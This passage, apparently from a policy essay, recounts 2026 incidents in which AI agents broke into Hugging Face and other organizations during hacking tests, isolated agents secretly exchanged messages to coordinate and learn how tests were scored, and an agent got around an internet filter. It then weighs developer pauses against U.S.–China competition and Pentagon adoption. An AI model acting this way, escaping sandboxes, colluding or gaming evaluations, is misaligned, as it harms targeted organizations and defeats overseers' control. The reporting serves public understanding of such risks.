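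### The break-ins and pauses of 2026

Hegseth wrote his sentence about imperfect alignment in January, and incidents that summer gave evidence of what it can involve. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests.

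The developers responded by slowing down. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training, the Press Trust of India reported, and the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

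None of this shows how often a model would mistranslate a call or misread an image. The agents were taking hacking tests, some of which were badly set up. The incidents bear more directly on Agent Network, Hegseth's battle-management project, because an agent that ignores the limits of its task is a hazard in any command system. They also give a reason to doubt the rule that the newest models should enter service within 30 days, since a developer with strong commercial reasons to release its newest model decided that it was not ready.

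The reply is that China gains whenever an American company pauses. Supporters of faster development fear that stricter rules could end the United States' lead of about six months, Hindustan Times reports, and Cameron Stanley's remark about unilateral disarmament is part of the same argument. If Chinese companies kept working at full speed, a two-week pause would use up about 8% of that lead, and several long pauses could use up all of it. But some Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, so a pause in the United States may slow them a little too. The Pentagon would also keep the models it already has during a pause in training new ones.

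The reply is strongest for computer security. Chinese hackers have already penetrated American communications and infrastructure networks. Officials at the National Security Agency argue that finding and fixing flaws in American military systems would be much harder without Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. A recently departed senior official compared giving it up completely to unilateral disarmament. Delay does definite harm here, because intruders can use a flaw until it is fixed. The agency can also try the model on an isolated copy of a network, where a mistake is easy to undo, so this use would probably pass the cost-of-delay test.

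The Pentagon nevertheless came close to giving up Anthropic's products in its weapons, for reasons unrelated to testing. In mid-July, after the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on use, the Air Force told major contractors to remove the products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told the contractors they did not have to do so immediately.
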